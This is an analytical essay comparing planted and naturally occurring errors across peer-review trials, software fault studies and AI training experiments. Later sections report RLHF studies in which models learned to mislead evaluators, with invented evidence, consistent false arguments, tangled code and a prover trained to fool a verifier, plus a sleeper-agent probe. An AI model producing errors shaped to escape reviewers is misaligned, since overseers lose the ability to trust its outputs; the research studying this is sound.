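Reviewers who find a fatal flaw may see little point in looking for more, since they have already given the editor a reason to reject the paper. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, says this is how she responded as a reviewer in the 1998 *BMJ* experiment. In a pair of letters to *Times Higher Education* by Greenhalgh and Wells, she recalls telling the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable. She listed three fatal flaws and offered a fuller list, which nobody requested. She thinks many others would have done the same. She also objects to the experiment's treatment of reviewing as spotting errors, because she sees it as a matter of interpretation and judgment.

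Greenhalgh is right that the count understates what a reviewer could find if she stopped once she had enough to reject the paper. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers in their own trial may have done this. But stopping early can't fully explain the low averages. If Greenhalgh's three flaws were among the eight planted errors, she scored three, which is above the average of two. Many other reviewers must have reported one planted error or none to bring the average that low.

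The later trial gives stronger evidence. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had found no flaw they considered fatal that would make them stop looking, yet they found fewer errors than reviewers who recommended rejection. Most of them did not report the biased randomization. Some may have noticed it and thought it minor, but a reviewer who notices biased randomization and doesn't report it helps the editor little more than one who misses it.

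Stopping early also distorts the measured differences between errors. A reviewer who writes down the most glaring flaws and then stops will miss some subtler ones that a longer search would have found, so the measured detection rates for subtle errors are too low because those errors shared a paper with obvious ones. This weakens the argument from selection, because if training removes the obvious errors from a model's output, reviewers may spend the extra time finding subtler ones. The survivor formula omits this possibility because it treats each error's detection probability as fixed. A trial that planted one error in each paper would avoid the problem.

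### Listing errors and rejecting papers

On the second paper, the untrained reviewers reported 24 percent of the major errors, and 76 percent of these reviewers recommended rejection. Peer review seems to work fairly well when judged by those recommendations, even though the error detection rate alone would make it look hopeless.

Much of the gap comes from the number of errors. If a reviewer has a 24 percent chance of finding each of nine errors, independently, the chance of finding at least one is just over 91 percent. A reviewer can therefore miss most of the errors and still see that the paper is flawed. If the paper has only one error, the chance is 24 percent. The rate per error is therefore more relevant for a program that is correct except for one bug.

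The 76 percent rejection rate also has no baseline, because every reviewer received the paper with the planted errors and none received the original. Some reviewers may have rejected it because they disliked the topic or found the results dull. To separate error detection from general severity, an experimenter would have to send the original to a comparison group.

Reviewers' recommendations can also change independently of how many errors they find. Godlee and colleagues found that reviewers who didn't know who wrote the paper had about half the odds of recommending rejection, yet reported about as many of the planted weaknesses as other reviewers. In the training trial, reviewers given the home package no longer found significantly more errors than untrained reviewers by the third paper, but 91 percent of them recommended rejecting it, against 74 percent of the untrained group. Training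 seems to have made them stricter for longer than it made them better at finding errors. A rater who becomes stricter without finding more errors will reject more good work along with the bad, and a reward model trained on that rater's verdicts will learn little about which errors matter.

### Trial conditions and ordinary reviewing

Several features of these trials make reviewers look worse than they usually are. In the later trial, the *BMJ* told its reviewers that the papers were part of a study and did not pay them, so some may have made less effort than they would for a real submission. The topics were also outside the reviewers' fields, though the researchers tried to offset this by choosing subjects that apply to all areas of health care. The audit experiments suggest that people perform worse outside their speciality.

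Other features of these trials make reviewers look better at finding errors. People who know that someone is checking their work may take more care. Some reviewers searched the literature, discovered that the test paper came from a published article and concluded that someone had tampered with it, so they looked harder for errors. Others made the same discovery and assumed that the paper must be good. The *BMJ* would also not normally send out such a bad paper for review, and after finding three or four serious flaws a reviewer is likely to become suspicious of the rest. In ordinary work, and in the output of a capable model, errors are further apart and the reader has no such reason for suspicion.

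Only 48 percent of the reviewers whom Schroter and colleagues assessed agreed to take part, and nobody knows how those who declined would have done. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found 2.11 major errors in it on average, compared with 2.67 for those who continued. So few dropped out that losing them raised the average by only about a tenth of an error.

The earlier trial tested whether knowing about the experiment affected reviewers' performance. Its fifth group received the paper in the journal's usual manner and did not know about the study, while the fourth group worked under the same conditions but knew. Godlee and colleagues found no significant differences between any of their groups. With about 44 reports in each group, they could have missed a modest effect but probably not a large one. This is the best evidence that reviewers' awareness of being studied neither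 explains the low detection rates nor inflates them much.

Peer reviewers usually work with limited time and little training. In the *BMJ* training trial, they spent a little under two hours per paper on average, and the editor in Martyn's piece admits that hardly anyone is trained to review. Raters of AI output may have more guidance, but they often have far less time.

Experiments inside live peer review avoid the artificial conditions. In a survey revised in January 2026, Boudreau collects randomized experiments that journals, conferences and funding agencies have run on their real submissions. He still describes causal research on peer review as limited. Such experiments can vary who reviews a paper and what the reviewers know about its authors, but they can't give a detection rate unless someone independently establishes which errors the papers contained.

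## Planted, natural and deliberately subtle errors compared

Judging by the journal trials, experimenters plant errors that a competent reviewer should catch. The trials can't show whether these errors are easier to find than ordinary mistakes, because nobody established which ordinary mistakes the papers contained. Software engineers are better able to make that comparison, because they can run a program to see whether it fails, they keep records of real faults, and they have been planting artificial ones for about fifty years. Their results conflict, largely because different groups of researchers obtained their planted and real errors in different ways.

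### Estimating the errors nobody found

In the early 1970s Harlan Mills, a mathematician at IBM, proposed planting faults in a program to estimate how many real ones it contained. Biologists count fish the same way, by tagging some, releasing them and seeing what share of the next catch is tagged.

**estimated real faults = planted faults × real faults found ÷ planted faults found**

Suppose a team plants 100 faults in a program, and its testers find 60 of them along with 30 real faults. If the testers also found 60 percent of the real faults, the program started with 50 real faults and still has 20.

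The estimate is accurate only if testers are as likely to find a real fault as a planted one. If they are half as likely to find real faults, they found only 30 percent of them, so the program started with 100 real faults and still has 70, not the 20 the team believes remain. In general, the true number of real faults is the estimate multiplied by the detection rate for planted faults and divided by the rate for real ones. If real faults are easier to find than planted ones, the estimate is too high.

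A team can also do without planting. It asks two reviewers to work separately, treats the errors that the first one found as the planted set, and sees how many of them the second one finds. These errors are certainly realistic, but they are also errors that someone has caught, and such errors are easier than average. A kind of error with detection probability d enters the caught set in proportion to d. With mean m and variance V, as before, the second reviewer's rate on that set is

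**detection rate among errors already caught = m + V / m**

This is the counterpart of the survivor formula. In the earlier example with three kinds of error, a reviewer catches 33 percent of all errors, 27 percent of those that one colleague has missed, and 46 percent of those that one colleague has caught. If a document contained 90 such errors, two reviewers would each find about 30, with about 14 in common, and from that overlap they would estimate a total of about 65.

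Most collections of real errors include only those that somebody found, which makes real errors look easier to detect than they are. This bias affects nearly every comparison below.

### Faults made by rule and faults made by hand

Researchers who study software testing usually plant faults with a tool that follows fixed rules. The tool makes one small change to a program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, reversing a condition or deleting a statement. Researchers call each altered version a mutant.

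Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared mutants with real faults and with faults planted by hand. The 38 real faults came from Space, a program of about 6,000 lines developed at the European Space Agency. The hand-planted faults were in the Siemens suite, a set of seven much smaller programs. Ten people wrote those faults, mostly without seeing one another's work, and tried to make them as realistic as possible. For each program, Andrews and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests and counted the mutants and faults each set detected.

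In Space, the tests detected an average of 75 percent of the mutants and 77 percent of the real faults. Mills's method, with mutants as the planted faults, would have estimated 39 real faults, one more than there were. In the Siemens programs, the tests detected at least 90 percent of the mutants but only 63 to 93 percent of the hand-planted faults, depending on the program. The average hand-planted fault showed up in 3.5 percent of individual tests, compared with 14 percent for the average real fault in Space.

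So the people who were trying to be realistic produced faults that were harder to find than the real ones, partly on purpose. The suite's creators ran the faults they first collected against a pool of tests, then discarded about 38 percent as too easy, because 350 or more tests detected them, and another 18 percent as too hard. Contrary to the argument's first premise, these experimenters measured what their tests missed and used the result to decide which faults to keep.

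Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that the real and the hand-planted faults were never in the same program, which weakens the comparison. They argue that differences between the programs can't explain the result, because mutants were harder to detect in Space than in most of the Siemens programs, while faults were easier to detect. That seems right to me, but the evidence includes only one program with real faults, and all 38 of those faults had already been found and corrected.

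*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) used mutants instead of the default faults in a standard repository. Tests detected 60 percent of the default faults, and the researchers considered them too trivial. They also removed any mutant that tests were bound to detect if they detected another one, which tends to leave the harder mutants. Mutants were chosen here as the more difficult faults, although they had been the easy kind of planted fault in the 2005 comparison, so a detection rate for planted errors depends partly on how difficult the experimenter wanted the errors to be.

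Even when detection rates are equal, the tests that find mutants may not be the ones that find real faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) examined this in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, using 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs and 230,000 mutants. They call a real fault coupled to mutants if tests that detect those mutants also detect the fault. Of the real faults, 73 percent were coupled. Coupling another 10 percent would have required new or stronger rules for making mutants, and the remaining 17 percent had no counterpart among the mutants.

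*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults and found that about 10 percent of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault. So a mutant picked at random probably doesn't closely resemble any of the real faults in the study, even though most real faults resemble some mutant.

A mutant usually differs from the correct program in a single place. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) cites two counts of real faults, in which more than 70 percent and more than 50 percent involved several locations. It also describes two edits that fail fewer tests together than either does alone, so a fault spread over several places can be harder to detect than its parts. According to *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), the standard mutation rules may produce too many simple arithmetic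 and logic bugs and too few faulty algorithms. For deep-learning systems, *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, 2025) reports that no earlier work had systematically checked whether mutants resemble real faults.

The real faults collected by Just and colleagues had also all been caught, and they were heavily filtered. The researchers began with 1,179 code changes that developers had marked as bug fixes and kept only the 357 faults that they could reproduce with a test and separate from other changes. But earlier tests had missed these faults. In 258 of 480 comparisons, the test that exposed the fault covered no more of the program's statements than the earlier tests had, so the earlier tests had probably run the faulty code without failing.

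### Bugs that a tool injects

Security researchers look for bugs with fuzzers, programs that feed another program huge numbers of altered inputs and record which ones make it crash. To compare fuzzers, they often inject artificial bugs automatically. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on programs with injected bugs for a total of more than 80 years of processor time. Some of those programs also contained real bugs, 50 in all, listed in a public register of vulnerabilities.

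In the 16 programs from a bug-finding competition, the fuzzers found 828 of the 978 injected bugs and none of the 50 real ones. Most of the injected bugs they missed were in one program, which had 97 of a type that may be impossible to trigger. The fuzzers found one of those. In the other 15 programs, they found 94 percent of the injected bugs. Mills's formula would have given an estimate of zero real bugs.

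Bundt and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the bugs' location. An injection tool has to show that each bug can cause a crash, so it usually puts bugs in code that runs when the program handles a sample input. Real bugs tend to be further from that code. The scoring of journal trials similarly favours clear errors.

Injected bugs can also share a feature that makes them easier to find. Many in the study trigger when part of the input equals a particular number, and that number appears in the program's code. One fuzzer, AFL, found 15 of 861 injected bugs (2 percent) on its own and 655 (76 percent) when the researchers gave it a list of the numbers in each program. The increase reflects how the injection tool makes bugs much more than how well AFL finds other kinds.

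The count of zero real bugs found may exaggerate the difference between real and injected bugs. Bundt and colleagues left out the instrumentation that turns silent memory errors into crashes, because the injected bugs crash without it. A fuzzer could therefore have triggered a real bug without recording it. But somebody had already found the real bugs, perhaps by other methods, so they should, if anything, have been easier to find than undiscovered bugs.

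He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, compared planted and real bugs of the same type. They trained a model to detect where a program uses the wrong variable, with examples made by swapping variables at random. The model was close to perfect on new examples made the same way. When they tested it on real mistakes instead, the share of bugs it found fell by 56 percent, to less than half. A random swap often inserts an obviously unsuitable variable, whereas a programmer presumably confuses variables that look alike or do similar jobs.

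However, the model had learned from random swaps, so the drop partly reflects how unfamiliar the real bugs were, and they may also be harder to find. A human reviewer who learned about errors from textbook examples faces a similar problem with errors the textbook didn't cover.

He and colleagues then added correct code in roughly its natural proportion, citing an estimate of about 2,000 correct programs for every buggy one. Only 3 percent of the model's alarms were genuine. A trial that gives reviewers only flawed work can't reveal this problem of false alarms.

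### Bugs built around one checker's weak spots

In *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs*, Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues (2023) set out to plant bugs that are hard for code models to detect. Their tool, BugFarm, changes only the parts of a program to which such a model gives little weight.

BugFarm's bugs evaded the detectors it targeted more often than other tools' bugs did. One detector, trained on bugs from a rival tool, missed 59 percent of BugFarm's bugs and 42 percent of those from a third tool. The gap was smaller for a detector trained on real bugs, which missed 68 percent of BugFarm's bugs and 64 and 59 percent of the bugs from the other two tools.

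Existing test suites, however, failed on about 86 percent of the valid programs that BugFarm had altered, compared with about 60 percent for each of the other tools. Some changes that passed the tests were harmless, so these figures aren't quite detection rates. They suggest that BugFarm's bugs were no harder for tests to detect than the other tools' bugs, and Ibrahimzada and colleagues don't claim that they were harder.

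The researchers took 300 altered programs that had passed every test and asked 97 people, from beginners to experienced programmers, to decide whether each change was a bug. Three people judged each program, and the majority identified 143 bugs. Participants rated BugFarm's changes as harder to judge than the others. The ratings reflect how difficult the task felt, not how often participants were right, but they hint that people and models can share a weak spot even when tests don't.

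### The bugs contractors hid and the bugs raters caught

OpenAI made a more direct comparison with human reviewers in 2024, using models from the GPT-4 family. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to write criticisms of code, and they needed buggy code to train and test it. They drew on ChatGPT's answers to programming requests and assembled two sets:

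- **Inserted bugs.** Contractors edited ChatGPT's answers to introduce subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review.
- **Detected bugs.** These came from answers that a rater had scored low in the normal course of training ChatGPT, while pointing out a clear problem.

The researchers asked the contractors to test each inserted bug against an AI critic and confirm that the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They didn't strictly enforce this, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the critic and the researchers.

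Contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers then reviewed code from the two sets. They had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Other contractors, with a description of the known bug, judged whether each review had missed any clear and severe problem. Reviewers missed such a problem more often in code with inserted bugs than in code with detected bugs, and the inserted bugs were more severe on average.

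This is good evidence that planting an error does not in itself make it easy to catch. The contractors had the same background as the reviewers and were trying to make bugs that a reviewer would miss. The detection rate for their bugs would have been lower than the rate for the bugs raters had caught, so the first rate could not have served as an upper bound on the second.

But the detected set contained only bugs that a person had already caught once, as McAleese and colleagues note, so it left out every bug that raters had missed. Raters do miss serious problems, as a second look at answers they had rated "flawless" confirmed. Leaving out missed bugs could make the comparison with planted errors misleading. By the formula for caught errors, reviewers in the three-kinds example catch 46 percent of the errors that a colleague has already caught, but 33 percent of all errors. If they caught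 40 percent of a set of planted errors, the planted errors would look harder to catch than the detected ones but would still be easier than the model's errors as a whole.

Two other details may have widened the gap. The researchers chose detected bugs that a rater had described well, which probably favoured bugs that are easy to explain. Contractors added the inserted bugs to ChatGPT's answers, some of which may already have contained bugs, so reviewers of those answers had more to find before a review counted as complete.

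The detected bugs also aren't strictly natural errors, because ChatGPT had been through RLHF with raters from the same pool. Its output could contain errors selected to pass review, but these would be concentrated among the bugs that raters missed, which the detected set excludes.

One of the main limitations McAleese and colleagues list is that the distribution of inserted bugs is "quite different" from that of a language model's natural errors. They suggest training models to insert the bugs, which might produce errors closer to natural ones. Because most of CriticGPT's training examples contained inserted bugs, it learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among those bugs.

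The paper's appendix describes an experiment without this filter. The researchers collected solutions to competitive programming problems and used test suites, not people, to determine which were correct. They showed contractors one solution that passed and one that failed, and gave them 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Contractors did worse on harder problems, and by generating enough solutions the researchers could assemble pairs that people struggled to tell apart. Nobody had planted or tried to hide the errors. The task was too different from the code reviews to show whether these errors were harder to catch than the inserted bugs, but it does show that a model's unplanted errors can be hard for people to recognize.

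### Flaws written to get past a reader

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI had people write deliberately misleading summaries and compared these with ordinary summaries by people and by models. Criticisms written by a model helped reviewers find more flaws in all three groups, so unaided reviewers had been missing some deliberate flaws and some unintended ones.

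Someone who writes a misleading summary has to guess what readers will miss. In some computer security courses, one team of students hides faults in a program and another team audits it. The hiding team also has to guess, because it must choose its faults before seeing how the auditors respond. Unlike ordinary reviewers, the auditors have the advantage of knowing there is something to find.

In 2017 and 2018, James Lindsay, Helen Pluckrose and Peter Boghossian wrote 20 hoax papers for humanities and social science journals, and revised papers in response to reviewers' comments. Journals had accepted seven of the papers by the time the hoax became public. An author who fixes only what reviewers object to leaves in the flaws they missed or didn't mind. Honest authors also revise this way, so the errors in any published paper have passed at least one round of review.

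The hoax is more useful as an example of how reviewers' own responses can shape what gets past them than as a measure of error detection. A person made the changes, over a few rounds. The seven acceptances out of 20 don't give a detection rate for errors, because nobody had listed the flaws in advance and there was no comparison group of sincere papers with similar faults.

### How far reviewers' misses shaped each set

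The table orders these sources by how much human reviewers' misses influenced them, from least to most. Misses by tests or AI critics count for less in this order, because an error that one kind of checker misses may be easy for another to catch.

| Source of errors | What shaped them | How hard they were to find |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs that raters caught in ChatGPT's code | Raters' catches, the reverse of misses | Easier for people than inserted bugs |
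| Mutants and injected bugs | Fixed rules, and often a need to prove that the bug can cause a failure | From about equal to real faults to far easier |
| Errors in the journal trials | An expert's choice of what to test | No comparison with natural errors |
| Hand-planted faults in the Siemens suite | Test results, with the easiest and hardest faults removed | Harder for tests than real faults in another program |
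| BugFarm's bugs | A code model's weak spots | Harder for models, and people found them harder to judge |
| Misleading summaries and students' hidden faults | The writers' guesses about human readers | Unaided readers missed some flaws in the summaries |
| Bugs inserted for CriticGPT | Contractors' guesses about reviewers, and an AI critic's misses | Harder for people than bugs that raters had caught |
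| Hoax papers | Comments from real reviewers, over a few rounds | Journals accepted seven of 20 |

Output from a model trained with RLHF would come below the last row, because training shapes it over a very large number of attempts to win predicted human approval. Its errors aren't necessarily the hardest to find, though. A programmer who understands the code can hide a bug in it on the first attempt, without feedback, while training can only reward a well-hidden bug after the model has happened to write one. But the programmer has to know or guess what reviewers overlook, whereas training can favour errors that reviewers miss because of habits they don't know they have.

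## Training experiments judged by human raters

Researchers can test whether training favours such errors by asking people to check the same model's wrong answers from before and after training. Wen and colleagues ran what they call the first systematic study of this kind, with 150 hours of human evaluation. Their evaluators accepted far more wrong answers from the model after training than before. Other researchers later found serious problems in how Wen and colleagues had trained the model for one of the two tasks, so the results for that task deserve less weight.

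### The same questions, before and after

The reading task came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each question had two possible answers, and the model chose one and argued for it. The answer treated as correct came from three to five people who answered without a time limit. The programming task came from APPS, a set of algorithm problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

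Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues first trained them to imitate example answers and then applied reinforcement learning. For the reading task they did this twice, once with a task-specific reward model and once with a general one. The task-specific model was trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar questions, and the general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers.

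Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They had the passage in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. No evaluator knew whether an output came from the model before or after training. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, then dropped those who did badly in a trial round, such as readers who agreed with whatever the model argued, so the remaining evaluators were probably better than typical raters.

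| | False approval rate, before → after | Detection rate, before → after | Share of all verdicts that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 59.0% → 34.9% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 70.4% → 52.1% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The detection rate here is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators did not approve. The models barely improved at either task, but approval of their outputs rose by 6, 9 and 14 percentage points in the three settings.

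The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the questions are the same and only the wrong answers differ. Otherwise, training might have fixed the easy questions and left the hard ones, and reviewers would have looked worse just because the questions were harder. The comparison tests the fourth step of the argument, that errors become harder to catch after training, about as directly as possible.

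About 100 questions in each setting met the restriction, so each rate could easily be off by five points or so through chance, but the increases are much larger than that. They were also spread across most evaluators, since 71 percent made more mistakes after training with the task-specific reward, 76 percent with the general reward and 90 percent in programming. The programming result rests on only ten people, though, and just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049) in a test that compared each evaluator's error rates before and after training. Those ten spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tried slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes.

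### What guessing would score

The evaluators rated their confidence that an output was correct on a five-level scale, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 25. Wen and colleagues counted 75 and 100 percent as approval and everything else, including "not sure", as rejection. An evaluator who picked a level at random would therefore approve 40 percent of wrong answers, and one who tossed a coin to approve or reject would approve 50 percent. An evaluator who always chose "not sure" without reading the outputs would approve no wrong answers and so have a perfect detection rate.

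Before training, the readers' false approval rates of 41.0 and 46.7 percent were close to what guessing would give. Overall, they misjudged a little over 40 percent of answers, compared with half for guessing. They were only slightly able to tell right answers from wrong ones, which isn't surprising, since most people would need about 15 minutes to read one of these passages. After training, false approval was well above what guessing would give, and with the task-specific reward, readers made more mistakes than they would have by guessing. The model's arguments were leading them towards wrong answers, which is worse than leaving them uncertain.

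The programmers started with more skill. The model solved only about a third of the problems, so someone who rejected every program unseen would have been wrong about a third of the time. Before the model was trained, the programmers did slightly better than that, misjudging 31.3 percent of programs. After training, they misjudged 45.7 percent, clearly worse than if they had rejected everything.

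Wen and colleagues deliberately set the pay to encourage firm verdicts. In the programming task, a correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75 percent, while a mistaken one earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75 percent. Answering "not sure" earned $2. A rater who guessed at random would therefore average $5 by claiming full confidence, compared with $2 for answering "not sure". Wen and colleagues warn against treating the confidence levels as probabilities. The pay scheme probably raised false approval somewhat, but it was the same before and after training, so it can't easily account for the difference.

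### A reward made of two easy tests

Nobody had collected enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so Wen and colleagues based the reward on simple tests like those evaluators had written in their pilot study. They ranked each problem's tests by how many of the starting model's programs passed each one, and rewarded any program that passed the two easiest.

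This rule builds a persistent oversight into the reward. A program that fails only on large numbers or awkward inputs, like the function that returned zero for a list of negative numbers, gets the same reward as a correct one. The rule also matched the evaluators' verdicts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. Correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49, so passing two easy tests predicted approval better than being correct did.

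The effect's size is consistent with the survivor formula. A single round of review would lower the detection rate from 70 to 52 percent if the variance between kinds of error were 0.054, slightly more than the 0.042 in the invented example with three kinds of error. Training isn't a single review, but the comparison suggests that a fall this large doesn't require an extraordinary spread between easy and hard errors.

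The close imitation also limits how far the result applies. The reward was based on observations of the same people who later judged the programs, so it had largely the same weak spots as they did. The railway data suggest that reviewers with different habits could do better.

### How the wrong answers changed

In the reading task, the model invented evidence before and after training, but it was better at it afterward. Evaluators often found the earlier inventions irrelevant or nonsensical, while the later ones included quotations full of convincing statistics. The model also learned to argue consistently. One early answer switched from defending option A to defending option B, which exposed the error. Later arguments defended one option throughout, and any faulty causal reasoning in them was harder to spot.

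In the programming task, evaluators often looked first for lines that would fail in edge cases, such as code that reads past the end of a list. Training made those lines rarer. It also made the incorrect programs harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled branches, so evaluators gave up following the logic and relied on tests.

Wen and colleagues give an example in which evaluators approved the worse of two wrong programs for the same problem. The program from before training passed 58 percent of the full set of tests, and its clear layout made the error easy to locate. The program from after training passed only 27 percent, but it passed every test the evaluators wrote.

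Some of these changes made errors harder to catch by changing what surrounded them. Tangled code, for example, makes almost any bug harder to find. Surroundings also mattered in the journal trial, where reviewers found fewer flaws in a paper with a positive result. This effect doesn't fit the simplest picture of selection, in which training only shifts the balance between easy and hard errors.

### A control and a failed detector

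To test whether the flawed reward caused these changes, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for choosing the right answer or passing every test, and had people judge the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and false approval rose much less than with the flawed rewards.

The control is more convincing for programming, where evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched the truth better. In the reading task, the reward ignored the quality of the argument, so the arguments stayed unpersuasive and many evaluators chose "not sure", which the scoring treats as a rejection. The low false approval rate may therefore partly reflect weak arguments for both right and wrong answers, so a model could look safe by this measure and still be of little use.

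Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, an automatic detector that looks for signs of a fault in a model's internal activity instead of in its output. In earlier work by other researchers, a probe scored 99.3 percent, on a scale where chance is 50, at detecting wrong programs from a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the request. On the wrong programs from the RLHF experiment, the best probe that Wen and colleagues could build did little better than chance.

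This result parallels the report's main question, with a machine in place of the human reviewer. The detection rate on deliberately induced flaws did not carry over to flaws that emerged from training. This does not establish that selection was the reason, because the two cases differ in more than how the flaws arose. A model responding to a trigger may be in an unusual internal state that is easy to recognize, whatever code it writes.

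### The story the reward model never received

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reran the code from the reading experiment, which they wanted to build on, and came to doubt its result. They explain why in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). With the general reward model, they reproduced the basic pattern, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But each trained model gave the same answer to almost every question. Depending on the run, about 98 percent of its choices were A or about 98 percent were B.

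The reason was in the code, which cut every story off after 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average passage. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that the shortened version did not contain enough for 86 to 88 percent of the examples. It could answer well over 90 percent of the questions correctly from the full text, so it was a reasonable though imperfect judge.

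The reward models had even less information, since they received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story. A wrong answer with a good argument could therefore receive as much reward as a right one, which removed the advantage that correct answers have in the earlier formula. The model usually had no way to find the correct answer anyway. As in the case where correct answers are rare, it could gain approval only by making its errors more persuasive.

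Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then corrected the set-up. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model give its reasoning before its answer. With the story available, the reward favoured correct answers, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52 to about 50. An appendix gives 36 and 70 percent for the training run, which included a period when many answers were incomplete.

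They also put the missing-story problems back while keeping the other changes. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, which confirms that access to the story made most of the difference. Because accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, they conclude that reward hacking had already disappeared. That conclusion depends on their definition of reward hacking, which requires accuracy to fall. Wen and colleagues were concerned with approval rising while accuracy did not change, which could describe a model that earns more reward at chance accuracy.

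### What the original authors say

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because human raters can't read a long text to check every answer, and judges in earlier experiments hadn't seen the whole story either. They also consider truncation realistic, since it is common in popular training software and many companies can't afford to train on long inputs.

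This is partly right, because a reward model that reads every word of a 5,000-token story is a better checker than a person with three minutes. The repaired version's instructions also helped by distinguishing quotations that matched the story word for word from those that didn't. The repaired experiment therefore shows what happens when the reward model can check the truth, and is weaker evidence about raters who can't.

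But the original experiment went far in the other direction. A hurried rater can at least search the passage for a name or a quotation, and the judges in the earlier experiments had other help. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll point out that the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice without mentioning the truncation or the missing story. A developer who found that most training questions were unanswerable would normally treat that as a bug. The reading experiment is better described as showing what training does when the reward can't detect falsehood at all.

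### What survives the reanalysis

The reanalysis covers only one of the three settings, reading with the general reward. The task-specific reward model also lacked the story, so the same objection very probably applies to that setting, but nobody has rerun that experiment with repairs. More importantly for detection rates, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had no human judges. They measured how often the model was right, so their results don't show how often people would have caught its errors.

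If false approval had still risen from 46.7 to 70.2 percent in the repaired experiment, the share of all answers that were wrong but approved would have fallen from 24 to 20 percent, because wrong answers fell from 51 to 28 percent of the total. In the original experiment, the same increase in false approval raised that share from about 22 to about 35 percent. The repaired experiment's improvement in accuracy therefore probably made the model safer to rely on, unless false approval reached about 85 percent. Whether the remaining errors were as easy to catch as before could be established only by having people check those answers.

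The programming result is more reliable, although truncation affected this task too. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the model's input limit and lost their endings. Programs also had to fit within 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. This could account for some of the rise in false approval. However, the reward did contain some information about correctness, and such a reward would lead the model to pass simple tests and fail hard ones, as it did, with or without truncation. The control trained on all the tests supports this explanation, provided it had the same input limits. Nobody has retrained the programming model without these limits.

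There is one moderately good measurement of selected errors becoming harder for people to catch, and it comes from an experiment with ten students and a reward modelled on their own habits. The evaluators never checked planted errors in the same programs, so the experiment supports the fourth step of the argument but does not test the fifth, the comparison with planted errors.

### Training that makes errors easier to catch

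Optimization can also help reviewers. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models to solve grade-school mathematics problems while a smaller model, the verifier, learned to judge whether the solutions were correct. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that it accepted. People with limited time then checked solutions from different stages of training. As the provers' training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately.

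The second finding supports one step in the argument about selection, because errors optimized to fool a small model also fooled people. But the sneaky prover had to be wrong to earn its reward, a condition that ordinary RLHF never imposes. The helpful prover is closer to what developers want, and its training made human checking more reliable. Its reward required solutions to be both correct and convincing, whereas the two-test reward in the programming experiment could give a wrong program full marks.

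In older examples of over-optimization, people could usually reject the results easily. Besides the summarization system with the barely readable summaries, Wen and colleagues cite a boat-racing model that earned points for hitting targets and went in circles hitting the same ones. They also cite a chatbot that produced long, lower-quality answers after being trained with a reward model that had learned from votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They argue that such failures do limited harm because developers can notice them by looking at a few outputs.

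That account gives no detection rates for these cases, so they are anecdotes about how obvious the faults looked. But they fit the earlier distinction between a reward's own faults and those it shares with its raters. The programming reward had many shared faults because the experimenters had modelled it on human reviewers.

### Misleading answers counted by an AI judge

Two other related studies relied mostly on AI systems for scoring, so they show how often certain errors occur, not how often people catch them. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined AI assistants in a simulated shop. Its title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" to mean speech produced without regard for its truth.

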